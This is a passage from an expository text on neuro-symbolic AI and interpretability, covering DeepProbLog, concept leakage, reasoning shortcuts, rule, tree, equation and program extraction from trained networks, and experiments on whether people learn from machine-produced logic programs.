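The output part of a concept bottleneck is learned, whereas DeepProbLog uses a logic program that a person has written. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) extends ProbLog, a programming language in which each fact has a probability, so that a neural network can supply these probabilities.

Their main example is adding two handwritten digits. The program has two lines. One states that a network gives each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The other is the rule

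addition(X,Y,Z) if digit(X,N1) and digit(Y,N2) and Z = N1 + N2

where X and Y are images. To find the probability that two images add up to 1, the system works as follows:

1. It searches backwards from the conclusion. Only 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 give 1, so it ignores the digits from 2 to 9.
2. It runs the network on both images. Suppose the left image gets 0.8 for "0" and 0.1 for "1", and the right image gets 0.2 for "0" and 0.6 for "1".
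3. It multiplies the probabilities within each derivation and adds up the results: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50.

A person can trace this backwards and see that 96% of the total comes from reading the images as 0 and 1. They can also predict the effect of a correction. If the right-hand image is certainly a 0, only the derivation 1 + 0 remains, and the probability falls to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

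The training examples give only the sum, not the individual digits. If the correct sum is 1, training adjusts the network to raise the total above 0.50. A small increase in the left image's probability of "0" raises the total by 0.6 times that amount, while the same increase for "1" raises it by only 0.2 times that amount. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading the left image as 0.

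In this task the symbolic part improves accuracy. Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that chooses among the 19 possible sums:

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

DeepProbLog has an advantage because its program already contains addition, so the network only has to tell ten digits apart. With 300 pairs, its accuracy varied widely between runs. When the trained network was moved, without further training, into a program that adds two-digit numbers, 93.4% of the answers were correct.

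The numbers in the program can be informative too. In another experiment, the researchers replaced 80% of the sums with random ones and added a fact to the program meaning "this label is random". After training, the learned probability of that fact was 0.803.

The main drawback is the computation required. Finding the derivations and preparing them for calculation took 0.01 seconds per example for digit addition and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game, though the system can reuse the result for examples with the same structure. In the worst case the calculation is #P-complete, as is counting the applicants that a weighted sum approves.

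### A reasoning engine over emitted symbols

Doran and colleagues propose a "truly explainable" system that adds a reasoning engine to a network without changing how the network reaches its decisions. The engine only takes the symbols that the network outputs and uses a knowledge base to find how they are related.

Suppose a network refuses Ben a loan and outputs the symbol "recent default". The knowledge base might contain the statements that a recent default indicates a high risk of non-payment and that the bank does not lend at high risk. The engine can derive the refusal from these statements in two steps and show Ben both steps. Every applicant with the same symbols would get the same explanation, and the bank could keep its existing network.

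However, this derivation is separate from the network's calculation. If the network had actually refused Ben because of his postcode, the engine would still print the derivation about his default. Deleting the symbol "recent default" would change the explanation but not the decision. Koh and colleagues raise the same objection to networks that predict concepts and outputs side by side, because changing a concept has no effect on the output. To make the derivation a reliable guide to the decision, the bank would have to let the engine decide, as DeepProbLog does.

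Doran and colleagues suggest that methods for extracting symbolic rules from trained networks could help build such systems. Their position paper includes no implementation or experiment.

### Concept leakage

Even if the derivation does produce the decision, the network that supplies the symbols remains opaque. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found that the parts of the input that affected the concept scores did not correspond to anything meaningful. The network can therefore give a correct concept score for the wrong reasons.

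A concept score can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the bank forgets to include defaults among the concepts and trains both parts jointly on past decisions. The concept part could then learn to give an income score of 0.97 to applicants with a steady income and no default, and 0.91 to those with a steady income and a default. A person would read both scores as "has a steady income", but the output part can learn to refuse applicants who score 0.91. Anyone reading the scores would think that income was deciding cases that depend on defaults.

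*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as

leakage = H(y given c) − H(y given ĉ and c)

where y is the output, c the concepts as plain yes-or-no values, ĉ the exact scores, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, someone who knows only about income and guarantors can be sure of a refusal for the quarter who have neither. For the rest, the decision depends on the default and is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(y given c) is 0.75 bits. If the exact scores give away every default, no uncertainty remains and the leakage is 0.75 bits.

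Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They gave a model two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and asked it to tell odd digits from even ones in a dataset without fours or fives. The true value of both concepts is "no" for every image, so the output part should do no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time. The score for "is a four" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between fours and everything else, and this distance differs between, say, a seven and an eight.

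Another experiment used generated data with three independent yes-or-no facts, and the task was to tell whether at least two were true. A jointly trained model with only two of the facts as concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The two facts alone allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because they don't determine the answer when one is true and the other false. The concept part must therefore have encoded information about the missing fact.

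Mahinpei and colleagues tried several remedies, and none fully worked:

- Training the concept part without reference to the task did not prevent leakage. The result of 69% came from a model trained in this way.
- A spare unit for missing concepts did not consistently pick up the missing fact, and sometimes contained information about the other two.
- Removing correlations between the concepts left enough information to predict any of three digit concepts from any of the units.

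Rounding every score to yes or no would stop the bank's model from distinguishing 0.97 from 0.91, but it would also discard the model's uncertainty, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) aims to preserve. Mahinpei and colleagues add that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot about an image. The 112 bird concepts could transmit up to 112 bits, while naming one of 200 species takes fewer than 8, leaving ample capacity for a hidden code.

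Leakage also makes accuracies harder to compare. In the bird experiment, the error rate was about 4 points lower with joint training than with independent training. Independent training teaches the output part from true concepts, so that part cannot learn a hidden code. Some of the advantage of joint training may therefore come from leakage, and the accuracy lost by using a bottleneck without leakage may be closer to 6 points than to 2.

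Concept accuracy does not detect leakage, so recent work measures it directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second classifier performs better, the predicted concepts must contain extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separately scores what concepts reveal about the task and about each other, and compares pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage.

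Some developers may want to accept leakage, because a list of concepts is rarely complete and the leaked information keeps accuracy high. Koh and colleagues suggest a more open alternative, a side channel that carries information from the input straight to the output. But then a user can't cleanly change one concept, because the side channel may also carry it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as a direct route for both kinds of leakage.

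### Reasoning shortcuts

DeepProbLog's training examples contain no labels for the symbols, which creates a different risk, called a reasoning shortcut, in which a model obeys its rules and gives correct outputs but uses the wrong symbols. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with digit addition. Suppose the only training examples are images of 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the sum 5. A network could get both sums right by reading the digits correctly, but it could also do so by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

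Given images of a 2 and a 4, the model would then read them as 4 and 3 and answer 7. Anyone who looked at the derivation would find a correct addition of the wrong numbers. More images of the same two sums would not help, because the wrong reading fits them all.

Extra labels can rule out some of the wrong readings. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit the sums:

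| Labels in the training examples | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| sum | 60 |
| sum, and whether the left digit is larger | 15 |
| sum and product | 4 |
| sum, product, and whether the left digit is larger | 1 |

Swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product, so Marconato and colleagues are wrong to claim that together they leave only the correct reading. Their other solution, adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, does work because it forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the values of 4, 3 and 2 follow.

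The number of shortcuts can be very large. Suppose the bank trains a network to read loan documents using only the final decisions, and the loan rules turn the network's readings into decisions. If the network reads all the documents together, it can read each of the three approved kinds of applicant as any approved kind, and each of the five refused kinds as any refused kind. That gives 3³ × 5⁵ = 84,375 ways to read the documents that produce every decision correctly, but only one identifies every kind of applicant correctly.

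If a separate network reads each fact from its own document and receives no other input, only the correct reading fits all eight kinds of applicant. The network's input therefore matters more than the type of logic. Marconato and colleagues explain that all the main designs have the same shortcuts whenever the network is certain of its symbols, and *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that shortcuts can arise in any design whose training does not measure the quality of the concepts.

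Manhaeve and colleagues encountered shortcuts in their own experiments. When they replaced the written sum with a third image, the network soon read every digit as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. They also trained two networks on pictures of two coins, labelled only "same" or "different". Four solutions fit these labels, since either network can take either coin and both can swap heads with tails. The researchers ran the experiment 100 times with each number of extra labels, which gave the side of one coin:

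| Pictures with an extra label | Intended solution | Another solution | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Without extra labels, a quarter of the successful runs found the intended solution, as expected if the choice among the four solutions were random. Ten labels were enough to fix most runs, but the task is very small.

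Shortcuts matter when someone reads the explanation or changes the rules, but they do no harm while the bank only wants the same decisions from the same rules. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving model that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. It can confuse the two and still make the right decisions, but its explanation will give a red light as the reason for stopping when there was only a pedestrian. If engineers put the same network in an ambulance, with a new rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, it could drive on when there are people in the road.

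### Finding and removing shortcuts

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but it can be expensive. Ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every combination of concepts, and each added yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations. Other AI models can supply labels more cheaply, though they make mistakes even on basic concepts.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) needs fewer labels because it keeps a few labelled examples of each concept, averages the network's internal representations of them, and assigns each new input to the concept with the nearest average. If the concepts form separate clusters, one labelled example of each reduces the shortcuts as much as full labelling would. Concepts without a typical appearance may not form such clusters.

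Several remedies do not require concept labels. A network that also has to redraw the image from its symbols cannot give two different digits the same symbol, because that symbol would not determine which digit to draw. Manhaeve and colleagues stopped the collapse to 0 + 0 = 0 by rewarding the network for using all the digits about equally often. A weak reward failed, a medium one worked in some runs, and a strong one worked consistently. But this method does not ensure that the network assigns the right digit to each image, so it could still swap two of them.

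According to the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, full labelling and the method with averaged examples prevented all shortcuts in digit addition and in two benchmarks with geometric shapes. Redrawing the image also worked for digit addition. None of the four remedies tested on the driving task, including full labelling, prevented all shortcuts. Many other combinations of remedy and task are untested.

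Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. The tool countrss turns the rules and the available labels into a logical formula and estimates how many wrong readings satisfy it. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead searches for all the readings that fit, and adds constraints until only the intended one remains. It also shows that checking for swaps is not enough, because rules that exclude every exchange of two symbols can still allow a longer cycle, in which A stands for B, B for C and C for A.

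After training, a few labelled inputs can show what each symbol responds to. If the bank finds that its network has consistently swapped "income" and "guarantor", it can correct the names and keep the network. If the network outputs "income" for applicants who have either one, renaming won't help, because the symbols don't distinguish the two cases. Without any labels, developers can train several networks and compare their symbols on the same inputs. Disagreement between networks that all give correct outputs is a sign of shortcuts, but agreement does not prove that the symbols are right, since the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

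## How can symbols be extracted from a network that is already trained?

Developers have to build a concept bottleneck or a logic program into a system before they train it. A bank that already uses an ordinary network can instead translate the network's weights into rules or code, or fit a tree or an equation to its outputs. Either way, the bank gets a second model that people can read, and it has to check how closely this model matches the network.

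### Rules from single units

The decompositional approach takes the network apart and turns each unit into a rule. It assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off. A program then looks for combinations of inputs that guarantee that the unit is on, whatever its other inputs are. For the loan unit, with weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5, the search works as follows:

1. It starts with the positive weights. An income alone brings the total to 1, which is above the threshold, and so does a guarantor alone.
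2. For each of these, it looks for negative weights that could bring the total back below the threshold. A recent default would lower it to −1, so the rule has to exclude defaults.
3. It writes down the results: approve if there is an income and no recent default, and approve if there is a guarantor and no recent default.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For the bank that approves anyone who meets at least 15 of 30 conditions, the search would have to return 155,117,520 rules.

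Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that such rules often repeat a single pattern. Their method, MofN, looks for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true", which would describe that bank's policy in one line. It has six steps:

1. Group each unit's incoming weights by similar values.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average.
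3. Remove groups that never affect whether the unit is on, or that no training example needs for a correct answer.
4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares weighted counts with the threshold.
6. Simplify the rule to get rid of the weights where possible.

In the loan unit, income and guarantor form one group and default forms another. Step 5 gives the rule "approve if the number of true facts among income and guarantor, minus 2 if there is a recent default, is at least 0.5". Step 6 simplifies this to "approve if there is no recent default and at least one of income and guarantor is true".

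Step 3 can shorten a rule considerably. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a unit has three weights that average 6.1 and four that average 1.1. One large weight and all four small ones add up to 10.5, while two large ones add up to 12.2. If the threshold lies between these totals, the small weights never change the result, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 inputs with large weights".

Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on recognising promoters, which are short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene, and on finding the boundaries where cells cut out superfluous DNA. MofN's rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% for boundaries. A version of the exhaustive search with a limit on the number of rules agreed on 87% and 86%, using 322 and 364 rules. MofN used fewer rules than the 14 and 21 textbook rules from which the researchers had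 built the networks.

The rules were much worse at reproducing the network's mistakes. When the promoter network got a training example wrong, MofN's rules gave the same wrong answer only 10% of the time. A developer who wants to know why the network made a bad decision would usually find that the rules get that case right.

The textbook rules also gave every unit a name before training, and the method assumes that training does not change what the units mean. The units in an ordinary network have no names, so an extracted rule might be "unit 17 is on if at least 2 of units 3, 8 and 9 are on". Such a rule is symbolic, but it would not help a loan officer.

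### Trees from a network's answers

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoid this problem by ignoring the units. Their program, Trepan, uses the network only to answer queries:

1. It runs the network on the training examples and replaces their labels with the network's answers.
2. It picks the branch of the tree where another question could improve the match most. The score of a branch is the share of cases that reach it times the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
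3. It generates extra cases that would reach this branch, runs the network on them, and chooses the question that best separates the answers.
4. It stops extending a branch when the network almost certainly gives the same answer to every case there. The whole tree stops growing at a maximum size that the user sets.

Suppose 40% of applicants reach one branch, where the tree gets 10% of them wrong, and 10% reach another, where the tree gets half of them wrong. The scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so Trepan extends the second branch first.

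Trepan's main advantage over ordinary tree learning is that it generates extra cases, so it considers at least 1,000 before it chooses a question. Ordinary tree learning has fewer and fewer examples towards the bottom of the tree. But Trepan draws each feature separately from the values in the training data, so some of the generated applicants may combine facts that no real applicant would.

Trepan's questions can also take the M-of-N form. In a loan tree, the first question could be whether the applicant recently defaulted, and the second whether at least 1 of income and guarantor is true. This tree would have 3 leaves instead of 4, but a reader would still have to consider the same three facts. Craven and Shavlik therefore counted both the questions and the conditions within them.

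They compared Trepan with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. The table gives results on new cases:

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
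| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every dataset, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were much smaller for protein-coding DNA, with 36 conditions against 155 for C4.5, but had about twice as many conditions as C4.5's for promoters. The networks were small, with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. Trepan could also be applied to a larger network, or to any other model that can be queried, but its trees are only readable if the inputs are. Conditions on individual pixels, for example, would mean little to a reader.

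### Fidelity and size

Fidelity, in the table, is how often the tree gives the same output as the network. A larger surrogate can usually reach higher fidelity, so the user has to choose between a close match and a short description. The loan model has these surrogates, if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common:

| Surrogate | Conditions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 62.5% |
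| Approve if no recent default | 1 | 87.5% |
| Approve if income and no recent default | 2 | 87.5% |
| The exact two rules | 4 | 100% |

The middle two have the same fidelity, but one wrongly approves every applicant with none of the three facts, and the other wrongly refuses every applicant with only a guarantor. Fidelity is an average, so it does not show that each fails for a whole group.

Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 questions and acknowledged that only very large trees would closely match some networks. Their promoter tree gave a different answer from the network on about one new case in seven. The tree cannot explain the network's answer in those cases, and a reader who sees only the tree cannot tell which cases they are.

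Even perfect fidelity does not show how the network works. The loan rules and the weighted sum always agree, but only the weighted sum involves addition.

### Symbolic regression

Rules and decision trees are awkward for outputs that vary smoothly, such as a force or a price. Symbolic regression instead searches for an equation. A typical program starts with random expression trees, scores each one by its error and size, and keeps the best. It then changes these at random, for example by replacing an operation or swapping branches between two trees, and repeats the cycle many times.

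The search returns the best equation it has found at each size, and the user or the program has to choose among them. One method is to look for the point where extra size reduces the error most sharply, by calculating

score = ln(previous error ÷ new error) ÷ (increase in size)

Suppose a network has learned to output the loan unit's total, with small inaccuracies, and the search returns the equations below. The error is the average difference from the network's output over the eight kinds of applicant, with the last two values made up for illustration:

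| Equation | Nodes | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | – |
| x1 − x3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| x1 + x2 − 2·x3 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| A longer equation | 15 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The third equation has the highest score. The longest one fits slightly better, but its extra terms probably describe the network's inaccuracies.

Because the search is random, another run may return a different equation. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore reports how often each component of the equations recurred across 50 independent runs on the predictions of one small network.

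### Equations for forces and dark matter

The computation needed to search for an equation grows exponentially with the number of variables and operations, so searching for one that describes a whole network is rarely feasible. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, instead fitted equations to a network's parts. If each of two parts requires a search through a billion equations, searching for both together involves 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching separately involves only two billion equations.

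The network is a graph network, whose structure resembles Newton's mechanics. For each pair of particles, one component computes a list of numbers called a message. The model adds up the messages that reach a particle, and another component turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. If the messages correspond to forces, an equation fitted to them should be a force law.

With 100 numbers in each message, this did not work. Training rewards the network only for correct accelerations, so it can mix the force into all 100 numbers as long as the next component can separate it out again. No single number then follows a simple law. The researchers tried two main ways to make the messages more compact: allowing only as many numbers as space has dimensions, or keeping 100 numbers but penalising their absolute values so that most shrink towards zero. They then measured how well the true forces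 accounted for the strongest message components (R², where 1 is a perfect match):

| Two-dimensional simulation | 100 numbers | 2 numbers | 100 numbers with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gravity | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

Compact messages were therefore necessary, but the penalty did not always produce them. Cranmer and colleagues say the penalised models had the highest correlations with the forces, but these models failed for electric charges in two and three dimensions.

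For the springs, the search found that the main message component is approximately

0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles and r is the direct distance. This is almost the same as (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is zero when r is 1, the length at which the simulated springs are at rest. The numbers 0.60 and 1.36 show that the network measures the force along a tilted axis. The researchers had made the search easier by supplying the distances as ready-made variables, and even so it did not always recover the right law.

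They also applied the method to a problem with no known answer. They trained a network on a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter to predict how much denser each clump is than its surroundings. The extracted equation adds up the masses of neighbouring clumps, giving less weight to distant ones. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

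The researchers then repeated the training without the densest 20% of clumps and tested both models on them:

| Model | Error on training data | Error on the densest clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Equation | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The equation did worse than the network on familiar data but much better on unfamiliar data, so an astronomer would probably prefer it. Someone who wants to understand the network has reason to be cautious, because the equation behaves quite differently from the network on dense clumps. The researchers had also refitted the equation's constants to the simulation data, so the final version is no longer meant to imitate the network.

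A developer can also put an equation back into the network in place of the part it describes. *SymTorch* (2026) does this for layers of a large language model. Replacing one to seven layers made the model 2% to 19% faster and gave better results than skipping those layers. The speedup doesn't show that a person could follow the equations.

### Programs from recurrent networks

An equation has a fixed number of steps, whereas many tasks require a loop. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, recover loops from recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a "hidden state", a few numbers that serve as memory. Their method, MIPS, turns such a network into Python code:

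1. It searches for the smallest network that can learn the task with perfect accuracy.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and works out which bits or whole numbers the clusters represent. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states represent 1, 2, 4 and 5.
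4. It lists how each state and input lead to the next state and the output, finds the shortest formulas that fit the list, and inserts them into a loop.

In a network trained to add two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which represent two bits (the current digit of the answer and the carry). The extracted code takes the old carry and the two input digits. It sets the answer digit to 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and the new carry to 1 if at least two are. This is the addition method taught in school, applied to binary. With some manual work, the researchers also proved that the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly, which testing alone could not establish.

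MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding up the last few numbers in a list or tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd. The researchers had discarded any task that the network could not learn perfectly, so the success rate applies only to perfectly trained networks. The hidden states were also small. They held at most 81 numbers, and for 16 of the tasks they held only one.

The failures had two main causes. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the list of states, so no short formula fitted it. In other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number, the network used continuous quantities that do not form clusters. Bits are also hard to extract because MIPS tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters, and the number of ways rises from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

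The second step can make it obvious what task the extracted code performs. Michaud and colleagues present two programs for adding up the last five numbers. The one extracted without the second step starts with values such as 198, −11 and 483, and updates them with lines like "next a = −b + c + 190". The one extracted with it stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

### Programs from transformers

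Transformers process a whole sequence at once, so they need a different kind of program. RASP is a programming language whose basic operations match those of a transformer. A RASP program can select earlier positions in the text, combine information from them, and transform the result at each position. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate trained transformers into a version of this language.

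Their method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program with the same behaviour. This is possible if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its activations, can be replaced with fixed linear ones. The program can be very long. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model became 56 lines of code and a four-layer model became 16,201,616 lines.

The method then removes every part that has little effect on the output and replaces the remaining matrices, where possible, with standard operations such as "find the same token". This reduced both models to equivalent three-line programs. Each program calculates each character's share of the string and outputs the character with the largest share.

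A longer example is the four-line program for a model that reads brackets nested up to four deep and lists which symbols may come next. The program averages over all the symbols so far to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The start marker always occurs once, so its share lets the program compare counts at any length. The program allows another opening bracket while fewer than four are unclosed, a closing bracket while any are unclosed, and the end of the string when none are. One line is an operation without a standard name, and the researchers worked out what it does from its outputs on sample inputs.

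Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program and the model agreed on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested whether they could also handle strings of up to 150:

| Tasks | Model handles longer strings | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as copying and sorting | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms | 3 that don't | 0 |
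| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | 3 that don't | 0 |

Huang's group argue that models which fail on longer strings probably contain no short program, so a failed extraction is evidence about the model. The table supports this, but extraction also failed on five models that did handle longer strings, which means either that the method can miss a program or that some of these models don't contain one. A single failed extraction therefore isn't enough to tell whether the model lacks a short program or the method missed it.

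These transformers had at most four layers, and each learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model probably couldn't be written as a simple program, because its training data are so varied. They hope that parts of one could be, and note that a known mechanism for copying earlier text closely resembles one of their programs. Such a program would apply to inputs of any length, whereas the circuits that other researchers trace inside language models often hold only for one template or input length.

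*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how developers can avoid extraction by restricting the weights during training to those that correspond to a valid RASP program. Huang's group cite work by Friedman and colleagues (2023), Lai-Dang and colleagues (2025) and Zhang and colleagues (2026) on transformers designed to be read symbolically. Neither approach helps a bank that wants to keep its existing network.

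### Programs that remain hard to read

Python code is symbolic, but a long program can be as hard to follow as a network. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) provide unusually direct evidence of this in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*. They had a language model write and repeatedly edit programs, rather than extracting them from a network. The programs predict the choices of people, monkeys, rats and flies in five experiments with rewards. In the human experiment, people repeatedly pressed one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points.

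The first stage selected programs only for how well they predicted the choices. The best performed about as well as neural networks. They had comments and recognisable variable names, but the researchers found them repetitive, overwhelmingly long and difficult to interpret.

The second stage simplified the programs while keeping a set share of their improvement over models that scientists had designed by hand. It measured complexity by Halstead effort, which is intended to estimate how much work a programmer needs to understand a program:

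effort = N·log2(n₁ + n₂) × (n₁/2)·(N₂/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different operations and different variables or constants, N₂ counts every occurrence of a variable or constant, and N counts every occurrence of anything. The expression x1 + x2 − 2·x3 has an effort of about 29, and max(x1, x2) − x3 has about 12. The table shows the average results of simplifying, with the researchers' own judgement of how readable the programs were:

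| Minimum share of improvement kept | Effort compared with the best-fitting program | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | often not fully understandable |
| 75% | 14% | understandable with moderate effort |
| 50% | 10% | readily understandable |

Most of the programs still predicted choices better than the hand-designed models. The simplest ones also required less effort on average than those models. A separate language model had rewritten the simplified programs to make them more readable, so their lower complexity may not be the only reason they were easier to follow. The researchers did not test how accurately other people could apply the programs.

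The simpler programs did lead to new ideas. One, from the human experiment, was that people replace their estimate of a key's value with its latest reward, while their estimates for the other keys drift towards the recent average. If so, a high reward on the last turn should encourage people to press the same key again, but high rewards before that should encourage them to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the same dataset they had used to produce the programs, so an independent experiment would be stronger evidence.

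When the researchers first read the code, it appeared to adjust the estimate gradually after each reward, as standard theories assume. They noticed the simpler rule, which overwrites the old value, only after automatic tests that removed parts of the program showed that it worked just as well.

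## Can a machine's symbolic output teach people something they could not learn alone?

A rule or program can look readable and still teach people nothing. Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires that people who study what a machine learned do better on new cases than people who study only the training examples. According to Muggleton and colleagues, nobody had documented an attempt to meet this criterion before their own experiments, published in 2018. Those experiments and their successors all use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces symbolic output directly.

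### Inductive logic programming and invented predicates

An inductive logic programming system takes background facts, positive examples and negative examples, and searches for clauses that, together with the facts, imply every positive example and no negative example. At the bank, the facts would describe the applicants, the approvals would be the positive examples and the refusals the negative ones. Ana, who has a guarantor and no recent default, got a loan, so the clause "approve(X) if guarantor(X)" fits her. But it also implies a loan for Ben, whom the bank refused because of a recent default, so the system has to add the condition "not default(X)".

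To keep the search manageable, a system called Metagol fills in templates such as

P(X,Y) if Q(X,Z) and R(Z,Y)

With "grandparent" for P, "father" for Q and "mother" for R, the clause means that X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of Y's mother. Three more clauses cover the other combinations of father and mother. Metagol can also put a new symbol into the template and learn a definition for it, which is called predicate invention. If it invents a predicate like p1 for "parent", one clause for grandparent can replace the four. The examples contain no public name for the new concept, so readers have to recognise it themselves.

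### Names and program size

In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether invented predicates help readers. They gave four programs about a family tree to 78 cognitive science students who had all taken a logic programming course. Each program defined a relation called p, which meant grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent or ancestor. For each program, the students answered five questions about whether p holds between two given people and two about which people could fill a gap.

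The researchers varied three things:

- Some students saw the words "father" and "mother". Others saw q1 and q2, with two-letter codes in place of people's names.
- Each student saw two of the programs with the invented predicate p1 for "parent" and two without it.
- Some students had to suggest a name for p before answering the questions, and others afterwards.

The program appeared again beside the first question, so the scores depended less on memory than the definition of C(S,P) requires.

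Average scores were higher with familiar words for all four programs. Muggleton and colleagues estimated the advantage at 1.55 questions for grandfather (p = 0.03, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if names had no effect) and 1.12 for great-grandparent (p = 0.069). Replacing "father" with q1 doesn't change the number of symbols, so unfamiliar symbols make a program harder to understand even when its textual complexity Sz stays the same. Part of the effect may come from the codes for people, and for grandfather the effect also depended on whether the program included p1.

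The table compares the size of each program with the students' scores. The overall means are weighted averages of the scores the researchers reported for students who named p correctly, named it incorrectly or gave no answer.

| Program | Sz without p1 | Sz with p1 | Mean score out of 7 | Students who named p correctly | Their mean score | Mean score after a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
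| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students did best on great-grandparent, which is by far the longest program without p1, and worst on ancestor, which is short but refers to itself. Everyone read the programs in the order of the table, so practice may have helped with great-grandparent, but practice can't explain the low scores on ancestor, which came last.

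The invented predicate did not help in general. It should have helped most with great-grandparent, the program it shortens most. Even with that program, only students who saw unfamiliar symbols and later gave the predicate a name showed any sign of a benefit, and the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Students who recognised the concept answered more questions correctly, but this doesn't show that recognition caused the better answers. Some may have worked out the answers first and then noticed the pattern. Asking students to name the predicate p before the questions did not improve their scores. In a pilot study, some students had named the predicates in their notes unprompted, so people who benefit from a name may look for one anyway.

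### Rules against examples

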